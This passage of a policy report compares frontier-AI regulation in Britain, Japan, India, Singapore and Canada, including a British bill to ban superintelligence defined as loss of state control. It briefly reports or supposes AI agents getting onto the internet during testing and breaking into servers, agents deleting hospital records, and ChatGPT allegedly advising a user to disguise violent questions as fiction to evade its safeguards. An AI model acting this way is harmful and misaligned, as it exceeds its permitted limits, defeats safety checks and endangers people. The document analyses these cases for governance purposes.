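The only detailed proposal before Parliament comes from outside the government. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill on September 8, 2026. The campaign group ControlAI wrote it, with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, then asked Burnham to support the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

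#### A definition by outcome

The bill would ban the development, deployment and operation of artificial superintelligence. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, the published draft, defines this by what a system could do to the state. A system qualifies if both of these conditions hold:

- It can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police in their work.
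- It can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom because of that ability.

This is essentially a legal definition of loss of control from the state's perspective. It does not mention intelligence, training compute or how the system works. A system meets the definition if it "can" cause the damage, even if it has not yet done so.

The definition is narrower than systemic risk in some respects. It would probably not cover a faulty update that disabled half the country's hospitals, since the authorities could still do their work. It is also broader than the word "superintelligence" suggests, because it lists police forces and "circumvent" sets a low threshold. If a hostile state used a model to hide a serious attack from the police and intelligence services, a prosecutor could argue that the model met the definition, even though people directed it throughout.

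An earlier amendment from Sobel would have avoided this problem. It defined superintelligence as systems that can "autonomously compromise national security", among other things, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. The bill's main definition does not include the word "autonomously".

#### Precursors

A ban on superintelligence alone would be very hard to enforce, because nobody can safely let a system try to overpower the police in order to find out whether it can. The bill therefore also regulates "precursors", which are signs of superintelligence or steps towards it:

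| Precursor | What the draft includes | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | Computing capacity designed for AI | Designated suppliers record who uses it, how much and for what purpose |
| Skills | Independent ability to attack networks, manipulate people, acquire money or develop dangerous technology | Developers take precautions to avoid material improvements |
| Accelerants | Automated AI research and development | Intentional work on it is a crime |

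For the skills, "independent" means that a person's involvement is nominal, limited to carrying out the system's directions, or otherwise too small to amount to real control. An AI agent that plans and carries out a break-in would meet this test. A chatbot that explains a missing step to someone making a chemical weapon might not, because the person remains in charge. In that case, the bill would not cover one of the most widely discussed systemic risks.

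The rules on skills would affect today's developers, including those who aren't trying to build superintelligence, because the draft treats work designed to produce a material improvement in a precursor skill as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. A developer's good intentions would not be a defence. For example, a security company might train an agent to break into its clients' networks, with their permission, so that it can repair the flaws. The same agent could break into other networks without permission. Read literally, the bill could make the agent's developers liable to life imprisonment.

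Automated research carries the same maximum penalty. The term covers AI that designs, trains or tests other AI while choosing its own goals or methods, unless a person has approved them before each important stage. A developer could keep using AI in research if its staff approved each stage, but a court would have to decide whether an engineer who approved hundreds of proposals a day had really considered them.

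#### How a regulator could apply it

The home secretary would enforce the law and could delegate much of the work to a public authority. AISI would be an obvious choice because it already has staff who test AI models.

Suppose a developer in London trains a new version of its model. The old version could break into 10 of 100 practice networks without human direction, and the new one can break into 30. The regulator might proceed as follows:

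1. The cloud company's records show that the developer has used an unusually large amount of computing capacity.
2. An inspector enters the office, demands access to the model and tests it. The inspector can forbid the developer to watch the test or keep the results.
3. An expert decides whether the improvement is material, which the draft describes as a meaningful increase in ability. An increase from 10 to 30 would probably qualify, but an increase from 10 to 12 could lead to a long dispute.
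4. If the regulator reasonably believes that the developer has broken the rules and that continuing would contribute to superintelligence, the home secretary can suspend the work.
5. If the skill is approaching a level that threatens national security, the home secretary can issue an emergency direction for up to six months, and renew it, even if the developer has broken no rule.

Nobody in this example has to decide whether the model is superintelligent. Day-to-day regulation would rely mostly on the precursor rules, and the outcome-based definition would matter mainly in a criminal trial.

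The penalties would be much heavier than in South Korea or Brazil. A company convicted of developing superintelligence would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and the court would normally have to order the model destroyed. The bill would also protect whistleblowers and companies that report accidental breaches, provided they had taken the required precautions. Without that protection, a developer facing a life sentence might hide a dangerous result.

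The drafting needs more work. The clause that sets the fine for ignoring precautions refers to the wrong subsection, one that creates no offence. That error is easy to correct, but other problems are not. The home secretary would have to prescribe precautions that stop models from improving at dangerous skills but still let them improve at ordinary programming, and nobody has shown that developers can separate the two.

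The bill's reach is also limited, because an offence requires a substantial part of the work to take place in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, would therefore be much more exposed than a company that does all its research in San Francisco. To compensate, the bill requires the government to seek an international ban, but other countries would not have to agree.

#### Outcome or compute

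A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold such as South Korea's, but nobody can tell that early whether it will meet Sobel's definition, because a model's abilities become clear only after training, and sometimes only after someone has given it tools.

Defining the covered models by the outcomes they could cause avoids the known gaps in compute thresholds. The definition would cover a small model if hundreds of copies working together could overpower the state's defences, and would exclude a huge model that posed no such threat.

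A legal test based on an outcome leaves everyone involved uncertain. Criminal law should let people know in advance what it forbids, but experts can disagree for years about what a model could do in a war. Such a test is therefore a poor way to trigger routine duties, such as registration, and a better basis for an emergency power.

A law can use both a compute threshold and a test based on a model's capabilities. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the American House bill to ban superintelligence would pause work on systems trained with at least 10^25 operations until a new department had written safety rules, and would separately ban systems that could destroy or disempower humanity. The British bill would also provide for monitoring computing capacity, but it does not set a training compute threshold above which models are covered.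 Requiring developers to report models above such a threshold, followed by tests for dangerous capabilities, would give British developers more certainty than the present draft.

#### The second reading

The government opposed the bill from the start. It said a ban was not the "right approach", although it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

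Private members' bills, which come from individual members of Parliament, rarely become law without government support. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which gives an MP a short speech but no guaranteed time for debate. Such bills usually go no further unless they are high on the day's agenda or nobody objects, according to Parallel Parliament.

The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on November 13. There is no confirmed account of what happened that day. On November 18, Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, reported that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would lead the first Commons debate on the subject. If that debate was to be the first, MPs did not debate Sobel's bill on November 13. Either way, there is no sign that the bill advanced.

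### Burnham's statements of November 30

On November 30 Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that AI was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He relied on a letter written the day before by AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, which the government published that afternoon.

The directors were mainly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. They wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. Though they remained "highly uncertain", they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

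Burnham also cited a cyberattack that had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline the week before, and said that AI tools had enabled it. The National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Investigators had not established who attacked the department. Burnham gave no breakdown of the reports, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from frontier models. The Bank of England had also warned about such models that week.

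He proposed four guardrails for an international agreement, which 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
4. AI serves the public good, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

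Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies, to adopt these ideas in a "Manchester Compact" at its summit on November 27 and 28, 2027, which Britain will host. He also announced several domestic measures, and very few of them involve legislation:

| Announcement | Commitment to legislate? |
|---|---|
| Pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Yes, but for essential services, data centres and IT providers |
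| Amend that bill to require a review of whether it should cover government services | Yes, but only to require a review |
| Create an AI Cabinet committee under the prime minister | No |
| Seek agreement on the four guardrails and the Manchester Compact | No |
| Publish proposed AISI standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami | No |
| Ask developers to be transparent, and offer them AISI's evaluations | No |

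The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require the companies it covers to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This would help after an AI agent broke into a water company's network, but the water company would be the one required to report the attack. The bill as described does not require the agent's developer to test the agent beforehand.

The second and third guardrails are close to what the promised frontier bill could have required. Britain could make developers that operate in the country report incidents or accept independent tests without the G20's agreement. Stuart Harvey, who runs the data company Datactics, similarly suggested in response to Burnham that transparency be a condition of operating in Britain.

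An international agreement is worth seeking because it could cover laboratories that British law cannot. But the G20 includes the United States, whose president wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the summit to act, but as of December 1, 2026, there was no confirmed sign of a government bill on frontier models. The government planned to publish its next document, a National Cyber Action Plan, on December 9.

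## Japan, India and Singapore: guidance in place of duties

Japan, India and Singapore have mostly tried to influence AI developers through guidance. None has a law in force that, based on a frontier model's capabilities, requires its developer to test it, reduce its dangers or report incidents. Japan wrote this approach into a statute in 2025 but has been preparing binding duties since October 2026.

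### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI Promotion Act on May 28, 2025, and it was fully in force by September 1. The Cabinet Office begins its case for the Act by saying that Japan "is lagging behind in AI development and use" and that many citizens are concerned about AI. The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had already set the direction in *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* (2024), a white paper that aimed to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. It recommended voluntary action first, with as little binding law as necessary.

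The *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), in the government's English version from Japanese Law Translation, does not define systemic risk or set a compute threshold. It mentions crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement as possible results of misuse, and defines AI broadly enough to include both spam filters and frontier models.

The main duty on companies is in Article 7, which says that anyone who develops or provides AI products, or uses AI in business, "must cooperate" with national and local government measures. The article has no exemption for small or foreign companies, and it probably covers a developer's internal use of its own model, which South Korea's safety duties may not cover. But the duty requires very little. Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* describes companies' obligations as limited, though it advises foreign companies that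 do AI business in Japan to take the Act into account.

Article 16 gives the government its power to investigate. The government collects information about AI and analyses cases in which wrongful or inappropriate development or use has infringed people's rights. It can then give guidance and advice or take "other necessary measures". Despite its breadth, that phrase would be a weak basis for an order to a company, and the Act contains no penalties.

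### The basic plan and the guidelines

The Act also requires a Cabinet-approved basic plan for AI. The government adopted the first plan in December 2025 and started revising it about six months later. According to Nation Thailand's *Japan seeks global alliance with developers to curb AI risks*, the drafters had in mind advanced models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which could help attackers.

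The Cabinet approved the revision on July 14, 2026, a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so it was not a response to that incident. Nation Thailand's *Japan strengthens AI cyber defences in revised national plan* reports that the plan would substantially expand the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) and prevent excessive dependence on any one country or company. The second aim addresses the possible failure of a model that many institutions rely on, a systemic risk that laws on dangerous capabilities tend to miss.

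J-AISI would measure how well models can carry out cyberattacks and seek access to the newest ones through their developers and foreign governments. The government would then use the results to press makers of IT products to fix their software quickly, according to Asia Today's *日정부, AI 사이버공격 대비 강화*. These fixes would protect users even against a model whose developer ignored the Japanese government, but J-AISI would need access to that model, or a similar one, before attackers used it.

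The plan gives tasks to the state. For companies, the government issues guidelines under Article 13 of the Act, and a Cabinet Office outline describes them as a way to encourage voluntary effort. For example, Khaliq (2026) reports in *Japan AI guidelines urge against intellectual property misuse* that a draft code on intellectual property from August 2026 applies to foreign companies that offer AI services in Japan. The code carries no penalties, but the government will ask companies that don't comply to explain why.

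Separate guidelines for businesses deal more directly with loss of control. Two ministries plan to update them by March 2027 with advice on giving AI agents as few permissions as possible and stopping them when they behave abnormally, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI事業者ガイドライン、来年3月に更新版* (2026).

### What Tokyo could do about a foreign model

Suppose twenty Japanese hospitals use an American company's AI agent to manage patient records. After an update the agent starts deleting the records, and the hospitals have to turn patients away. Under the present Act, the government could take these steps:

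1. **Find out.** The developer has no duty under the Act to report the incident, so officials would probably hear of it from the hospitals.
2. **Ask questions.** The government could investigate under Article 16 and ask for the agent's logs. The developer must cooperate under Article 7, but would face no penalty for refusing.
3. **Test the model.** J-AISI could examine the version on sale. It would need help from the developer or a foreign government to see a withdrawn or unreleased version.
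4. **Give advice.** The government could advise the developer to reverse the update and the hospitals to disconnect the agent. The hospitals would probably comply.
5. **Go to the top.** The AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the prime minister and the whole Cabinet, may ask anyone for cooperation if it finds this particularly necessary. A public request from the prime minister would carry weight, but the company could still decline.

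The Act gives the government no further powers, so it cannot order the company to suspend the service, search its offices or fine it. The police could investigate a crime, and health officials could use their powers over hospitals, but neither would have general authority over the model. Cabinet Office staff have concluded that existing industry laws don't adequately cover companies that provide AI as a service, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026).

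The second step has already failed at least once. 日本時事新聞 reports that a government working group's outline of November 18, 2026, acknowledges that some companies did not cooperate with investigations under Article 16. The outline names neither the companies nor the subject of the investigations, so the refusals may not have concerned systemic risk. But a company that can refuse a routine inquiry without consequence can also refuse one after a disaster, when it has more to hide.

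An investigation might also start too late. A member of the working group pointed out that Article 16 is written for cases where someone has already infringed people's rights, and questioned whether officials can use it to ask for reports when an infringement is only likely.

### The amendment of November 2026

The working group first met on October 28, 2026. Three of its seven members had helped write *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), a draft for the ruling party that discussed whether frontier models needed legal regulation.

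To limit the new law, Cabinet Office staff proposed new binding rules only for specified risks from AI models above a certain level of performance. Existing laws and guidelines would deal with everything else.

On November 27 a government panel presented an outline of the bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) links the bill to the increase in AI-assisted cyberattacks and says it appears to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. Infobae's *Japón prepara multas para las empresas de IA, incluidas las extranjeras* (2026) gives more detail, most of it second-hand. The table combines this detail with the working group's outline.

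| | AI Promotion Act (2025) | Draft amendment (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Misuse in general, such as crime and data leaks | Cyberattacks, terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society |
| Companies | Anyone who develops, provides or uses AI in business | Providers of highly capable AI services with enough users in Japan, including foreign companies |
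| Duties before harm | Cooperate with government measures | Take safety measures, such as blocking answers that help with attacks |
| Incident reporting | None | Report serious harm or a concrete risk of it, by a deadline still undecided |
| Government powers | Investigate and advise | Demand reports, recommend corrections and then order them |
| Penalties | None | For disobeying an order or a demand for a report |

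In the hospital example, the developer would have to report the deletions, and the government could demand its logs. If the developer refused without good reason to correct the agent, the government could order the correction and penalize the developer if it disobeyed.

The penalty might still be small. The draft gives no figure, but the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported a maximum of 100 million yen (about $627,000), according to Infobae. That would be about 31 times South Korea's maximum but less than the $1 million that California can impose. Some members of the working group had suggested considering direct penalties and emergency orders where public safety is at stake, but the group's outline rejects direct penalties for what companies do or fail to do when they develop and use AI. A developer that released a dangerous model without precautions could therefore avoid a fine under this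 law by obeying the order that followed.

#### Who the draft would cover

The draft considers what a service can do and how many people in Japan use it. Training compute is one possible measure of capability. A member of the working group expected the compute needed for a given capability to fall, and wanted capability tests as well. These would help identify capable models trained with less compute, which South Korea's threshold could miss. The threshold for the number of users is still undecided.

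A test based on users makes sense for a national law because it shows that Japan has a real connection with the service, and foreign companies can use it to determine whether they have duties. But a model that only its developer uses has no Japanese users, so OpenAI's research model would probably have been exempt even if its agents had attacked a hospital in Osaka. The working group knew about this kind of gap. One member noted that industry laws don't regulate the development and testing of models, and the staff's first draft left open which stages the new law should cover.

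Companies that only build another company's model into their products would have lighter obligations. The working group thinks the original provider should take the safety measures, and that imposing the same duties on everyone who builds on the model needs careful thought. This would address BSA's objection to South Korea's rule on modified models. The approach works less well for open-weight models, because the original developer may be unknown or may have lost control of the copies. One member raised the problem of unknown developers, but no solution has been reported.

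The draft also proposes considering whether the government needs the power to inspect companies' premises and, if so, limiting that power and protecting trade secrets. Without inspections, officials would have to judge a developer's safety mainly from its own reports and whatever J-AISI can test.

The Japanese government plans a public consultation before submitting a bill to the Diet's ordinary session in 2027. VOV's *Nhật Bản thúc đẩy sửa đổi Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* says the government hopes to pass the amendment in that session. The present Act applies until then.

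Japan is also considering who should pay when an AI agent causes harm. A second panel began work on November 24 and aims to report as early as June 2027, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Govt Panel Kicks Off Talks on AI Liability*. Its examples are an agent making unintended purchases or failing to cancel hotel bookings, so the panel may say little about harm on a national scale.

### India's guidelines

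India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published its AI Governance Guidelines on November 5, 2025. According to the law firm Khaitan & Co (2025), they apply across all sectors and aim to balance AI adoption with protection for individuals, communities and national security. Their seven principles come from a report for the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank (JSA, *India Artificial Intelligence Governance Guidelines*, 2025).

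The guidelines sort risks into six groups: malicious use, bias and discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risk, loss of control, and threats to national security. They set no compute threshold, and none of the six groups triggers legal duties for developers.

Systemic risk here has the unusual meaning of disruption to the AI value chain (the suppliers, developers and users who depend on one another) caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability or changes in regulation. This would cover a country suddenly losing access to the one foreign model it relied on, but not a model helping someone make a weapon, which could come under malicious use or national security. The definition also treats new regulation as a possible source of the risk, while the EU treats regulation mainly as the remedy.

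*India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) also mentions that "societal and systemic risks" could slow AI adoption. This is a fair concern for a government that wants people to use AI, but it emphasizes lost trust rather than the damage these risks could cause.

The guidelines treat loss of control as a danger to public order and safety. Under their principles, people should keep meaningful control over AI systems "wherever possible", according to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office. That qualification allows for systems that act too quickly for anyone to approve each step, but it also lets the company decide when control is impossible.

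India's guidelines set up no licensing system, and a company that ignored them would break the law only if it also violated a statute. An earlier release by the Press Information Bureau (2025) makes them sound stricter, stating that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems".

India's guidelines rely mostly on existing statutes, including the Information Technology Act of 2000, the criminal code, and the data protection and consumer laws, and conclude that India does not need a separate AI law for now. The Information Technology Act matters most for systemic risk. Under rules made in 2022, companies must report many kinds of cyber incident within six hours, so an Indian company would have to report an attack by an AI agent even if the agent's developer did not have to. The government can also block public access to online services on grounds such as national security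 and public order, as it did with dozens of Chinese apps in 2020. It could probably block a foreign chatbot this way, but not an agent that attacks Indian networks from abroad.

The guidelines leave the technical work to India's AI Safety Institute, which conducts research, drafts standards and tests systems but cannot compel a developer to hand over a model. AZB & Partners' *MeitY releases Guidelines on AI Governance* (2025) describes the approach as a combination of institutions, voluntary measures and "techno-legal instruments", meaning technology that builds legal requirements into a system's design. Such tools could, for example, stop an agent from opening certain files, but someone would still have to require developers to use them.

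India has made binding rules on narrower problems. In February 2026 it required online platforms to label AI-generated content and remove illegal material quickly. There is no confirmed evidence that it proposed similar duties for frontier models after the incidents of July to September 2026.

### Singapore's frameworks and tests

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI (2024) covers nine subjects, including incident reporting, security and independent testing. Its recommendations, including those for model developers, are voluntary.

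A second framework, published in January 2026, covers AI agents. It recommends that organisations limit an agent's powers before using it, keep people accountable, add technical controls and help users act responsibly. For example, an organisation might let an agent read invoices but require a person to approve every payment. These recommendations are better suited to a bank or retailer that deploys an agent than to a laboratory that gives its agents hacking tools to test their abilities.

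Singapore also provides free testing software. AI Verify helps companies check their systems against governance principles such as fairness and transparency, while Project Moonshot tests language models and products built on them. Users can run standard sets of questions and try to make a model produce harmful answers. This lowers the cost of testing for small companies, but each company decides whether to test and what to do about a bad result. Prepared questions also have the same limits as in China's chatbot tests.

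Singapore's AI frameworks and testing tools are not binding on model developers. Developers must still follow general laws, including those on computer crime and data protection, and the country's financial supervisor has its own expectations for banks. Singapore's AI safety institute conducts research but cannot order changes to a model. As in India, no confirmed proposal for binding duties on frontier developers followed the incidents of mid-2026.

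### The case for guidance after 2026

Governments prefer guidance partly because they can change it quickly. Japan revised its basic plan about three months after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, whereas the amendment to the Act will not reach the Diet until 2027. But the Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, complained that the government had allowed less than a week for comments on the revised plan, and said it had objected to a similar process for the guidelines under the Act.

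The draft amendment could keep much of this speed by putting the duties in law and leaving the technical details to government guidelines, which officials could update as models improve. The need for speed is therefore a good reason to keep details out of a statute, but not to make the basic duties voluntary.

A second argument is that these countries have little frontier development to regulate. In *AIの現状と課題* (2025), Shoji Watanabe says that Japan is struggling to compete on scale in general-purpose models, although he sees potential in smaller ones. Strict rules could make it harder for local companies to catch up, especially if foreign rivals ignored the rules. SB Intuitions, a Japanese developer, told the working group that rules that don't apply to foreign services would put an unequal burden on companies in Japan.

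That is a reason to enforce the rules equally and set a high capability threshold, which would exempt most local models. The lack of domestic frontier developers also makes guidance less effective. The Japanese government lacks the informal influence over American laboratories that the Chinese government has over Chinese ones, so it would especially benefit from a legal power to demand information.

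Governments also fear that developers will stay away. The working group's November hearing gives some evidence on this, though the two American companies whose views became public disagreed. Anthropic said that voluntary efforts were insufficient and supported binding rules for the most advanced developers, including incident reports and risk reports every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations. Google warned against a rigid approach and opposed duties before release. It wanted any reporting duty to focus on incidents that had caused serious harm in Japan, which would leave out most near misses.

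Neither is reported to have threatened to leave. This is weak evidence, because a company at a government hearing has reasons to sound cooperative, and rules that large developers can easily follow may be harder for smaller ones. Light regulation doesn't guarantee access either. Britain had no binding duties for frontier developers when Anthropic decided not to give AISI its newest model before release.

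Opinion in Japan has also moved away from the idea that fewer rules are always better for industry. In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, seven members of the government's regulatory reform council argued in *成長戦略の実現に向けた AI 時代の規制・制度改革に関する意見* (2026) that modernising regulation could include adding or tightening rules, and enforcing them more firmly, where the risk requires it. The working group still thinks that regulating AI development itself would be inappropriate.

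Singapore has more reason than India to fear losing developers. It has only about six million people, so a company could withhold a new model there at little cost. Few AI companies would give up India's market of more than 1.4 billion people to avoid filing an incident report.

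## Canada: from a failed AI act to privacy and online safety bills

A Canadian bill that would have created safety duties for developers of general-purpose AI lapsed in January 2025. Two newer bills deal with public chatbots and personal data, but neither is aimed at frontier models, and neither had become law by early December 2026.

### The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. AIDA would have regulated AI systems mainly by how they were used. It placed duties on companies responsible for "high-impact" systems, which the government would define later by regulation. It defined harm as physical or psychological harm to an individual, damage to an individual's property, or economic loss to an individual. This definition could have covered an attack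 on a power grid, since it would harm many individuals, but a developer would have had no duty to look for that risk unless its system counted as high-impact.

In late 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent a House of Commons committee amendments that listed seven classes of high-impact use, including hiring, healthcare and policing, and added separate duties for general-purpose systems. Before first offering such a system, a company would have had to assess the harm that foreseeable uses could cause, take measures to reduce it, test whether the measures worked, and explain in plain language what the system could and could not do. Once the system was in use, the company would have had to monitor it and report serious harm.

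The committee was still working on the bill when then Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on January 6, 2025. Prorogation ended the session and terminated every government bill that had not passed, including this one.

For frontier models, the main loss was the duties in the amendments. These would have applied to developers regardless of how customers used their models, and cyberattacks were a foreseeable use by 2023. But the amendments set no compute threshold or capability test, so a start-up with a modest chatbot would have had much the same duties as OpenAI. The duties also applied only to companies that offered their systems to others, which would have excluded most internal deployment. Even so, no other Canadian bill has proposed a general risk assessment before release, or incident reports, for general-purpose models.

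The government has not tried to revive AIDA. In its national AI strategy of June 2026, it indicated that it would deal with AI risks through targeted legislation, according to DLA Piper's *Canada tables Bill C-36* (2026). Two bills followed within days of each other, C-34 on online safety and C-36 on privacy. The law firm WeirFoulds notes that C-36 succeeds the privacy part of the old bill but contains no equivalent of its AI part.

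### Bill C-34: duties for public chatbots

Marc Miller, the culture minister, introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on June 10, 2026. Its best-known provision would keep children under 16 off social media. It would also impose a "duty to act responsibly" on the companies behind AI chatbots. A Government of Canada (2026) news release divides this duty into three requirements:

- A company must reduce the risk that its chatbot communicates harmful content.
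- It must reduce the risk that the chatbot engages in harmful behaviour.
- It must be open about its reporting thresholds in a crisis, for example when a user intends to hurt himself or someone else.

Harmful content includes encouragement of violence. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada’s Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) explains that the bill would also require crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, and would forbid chatbots from posing as humans. Each regulated company would have to carry out and publish a digital safety plan, according to BLG's *Canada moves to regulate online safety* (2026), which would give outsiders something to check. South Korean developers, by contrast, send their safety results to a ministry and don't have to publish them.

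These duties concern what a chatbot does to the person using it, or encourages that person to do. "Harmful content" probably would not include working code for a cyberattack, which looks much like the code that security engineers ask for every day. "Harmful behaviour" could in principle cover a chatbot that uses tools to break into someone's network. But the government presents the bill as protection for children and victims of online abuse, and a regulator would probably read the phrase with that purpose in mind.

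How strict the duties are will depend on regulations that do not exist yet. The law professor Michael Geist complains that the bill leaves dozens of key issues to these regulations. Geist (2026), *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, recounts that one member of Parliament defended this by claiming that a bill settling everything would run to 1,500 pages. Some delegation is sensible, since a crisis protocol written into a statute in 2026 could be out of date by 2028. But companies cannot yet tell from the bill how well their protocols must work.

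Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, says that chatbots tend to affirm whatever a user tells them, because people like agreement, and that this can be dangerous for someone with delusions. A protocol that starts when a user announces a plan would come too late if the chatbot had been agreeing with the user for months.

### Bill C-36: a privacy law with large penalties

Evan Solomon, the minister for AI, introduced Bill C-36 on June 15, 2026. It would replace the federal privacy law for private companies, which is about 25 years old, and give enforcement to a new body.

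Reports of the penalties differ because the bill contains two scales. The official figures, from a Government of Canada (2026) backgrounder, are these:

| | Maximum, whichever is greater |
|---|---|
| Administrative penalties | C$10 million (about $7.1 million) or 3% of global revenue |
| Fines for the most serious offences | C$25 million (about $17.8 million) or 5% of global revenue |

Legal 500's *Privacy Reform Hits The M&A Deal Table* (2026) explains that the higher scale applies to fines "on indictment", which a criminal court would impose, for certain violations that a company commits knowingly. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, writes that the new commission itself could impose the C$25 million or 5%, but this report appears to merge the two scales.

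In September Solomon promised "a regulator with teeth" that could impose "billions of dollars in fines", as BetaKit reported. Only very large companies could be fined that much, since an administrative penalty of C$2 billion would require global revenue of about C$67 billion. The percentages still make these penalties far more serious than those in South Korea's law or Brazil's bill.

The five-member commission could also issue binding orders. It would take over responsibility for private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner, whose office has investigated xAI's chatbot Grok. It would enforce C-34 as well, so one body would supervise both chatbots and personal data.

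These powers are hard to apply to frontier models because of what triggers them. C-36 applies when a company collects, uses or discloses personal information, and its AI provisions concern automated decisions about individuals. People could ask why a system had made a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on them, and companies would have to describe their use of such systems in their privacy policies. A bank that let a model reject loan applications would therefore have to explain a rejection to an applicant who asked. But these provisions would not require any explanation from a developer whose model could find unknown flaws in the bank's software, since finding a flaw is not a decision about an individual.

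### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had used ChatGPT, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Five of the victims were students at the local secondary school. The shooting has shaped Canada's debate about AI more than any other event, though it was not a systemic risk in the broad sense, because the harm did not spread through a market or a public service.

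OpenAI says it flagged her account for violent content in June 2025, about eight months before the attack. The company banned the account and considered telling the police, but decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan to hurt anyone, which was its threshold for reporting at the time. It contacted the police only after the shooting. OpenAI also says it found that she had opened a second account after the ban, and that it has since changed its criteria so that it would report a similar case.

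More serious claims came in September, when the American magazine Mother Jones published details of her alleged conversations. CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) summarises the allegations that ChatGPT vividly described how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom and advised her to present her questions as fiction to get around its safeguards.

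If C-34 had been in force, it would have applied to ChatGPT as a chatbot open to the public, and OpenAI would have needed measures against content that encourages violence. Users have long disguised dangerous questions as fiction, so a safety plan that ignored this trick would have been hard to defend. One terrible conversation would be strong evidence that the measures had failed, but because the duty is to reduce a risk, the regulator would still have to show that they were inadequate for the service as a whole.

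It is harder to say whether the bill would have changed OpenAI's decision of June 2025. OpenAI would have needed a crisis protocol for violence and would have had to disclose its threshold for reporting users. The government describes this disclosure as a duty of transparency, so the bill does not seem to set the threshold itself. OpenAI could perhaps have published a rule that it calls the police only about credible and imminent plans, applied it to this account, and made the same decision. Publishing the rule would, however, have let outsiders criticise it before anyone died.

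Later regulations might set a minimum standard, but choosing one would be difficult. If the threshold were low, companies would report novelists, angry teenagers and people who need medical help more than police attention, and police would have to find the few dangerous people among them. Companies would repeat the decision of June 2025 if the threshold were high. The best argument for a legal standard is that a company should not make this choice alone and in private.

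#### Whether to change the Criminal Code

British Columbia is suing OpenAI, and the province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code. She argues that the right changes would alter companies' behaviour by creating "a clear line to accountability". The office of the federal justice minister, Sean Fraser, replied that criminal law is already "technology-neutral" and applies to technology companies as it does to any other company. It also pointed to Bill C-34.

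Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, agrees with the federal government that new offences are unnecessary. He thinks existing offences and C-34 together would give police and prosecutors adequate tools. C-34 does not amend the Criminal Code, but it would make such cases easier to argue in court by establishing what an AI company is legally responsible for.

Diab's point is persuasive for chatbots. Canadian prosecutors can already charge an organisation with criminal negligence, but they must show that it fell far below a proper standard of care, and there is little agreement yet on what proper care for a chatbot is. A statutory duty would help define it. Sharma is right that the duty would do nothing until the bill passes. Her request is also not limited to chatbots, so a well-drafted offence might apply to systems that C-34 leaves out. Australia is planning a criminal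 offence of its own.

### An attack during internal testing

Suppose a developer in Toronto repeats OpenAI's July 2026 test with an unreleased model, and its agents get onto the internet and break into another company's servers.

C-34 would probably not apply. Section 2 defines a chatbot service as a "publicly available AI system" that communicates in natural language, according to the law firm BD&P's *Safe Social Media Act Tabled in the House of Commons*. A model that only its developer can use is not publicly available. Agents that write commands and pass messages to one another would also not be having the kind of conversation the definition describes.

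| Proposed duty | ChatGPT, in the Tumbler Ridge case | The unreleased model |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the risk of harmful content and behaviour (C-34) | Applies | Does not apply, because the public cannot use the model |
| Have a crisis protocol and disclose reporting thresholds (C-34) | Applies | Does not apply |
| Publish a digital safety plan (C-34) | Applies | Applies only to any public chatbot the company also runs |
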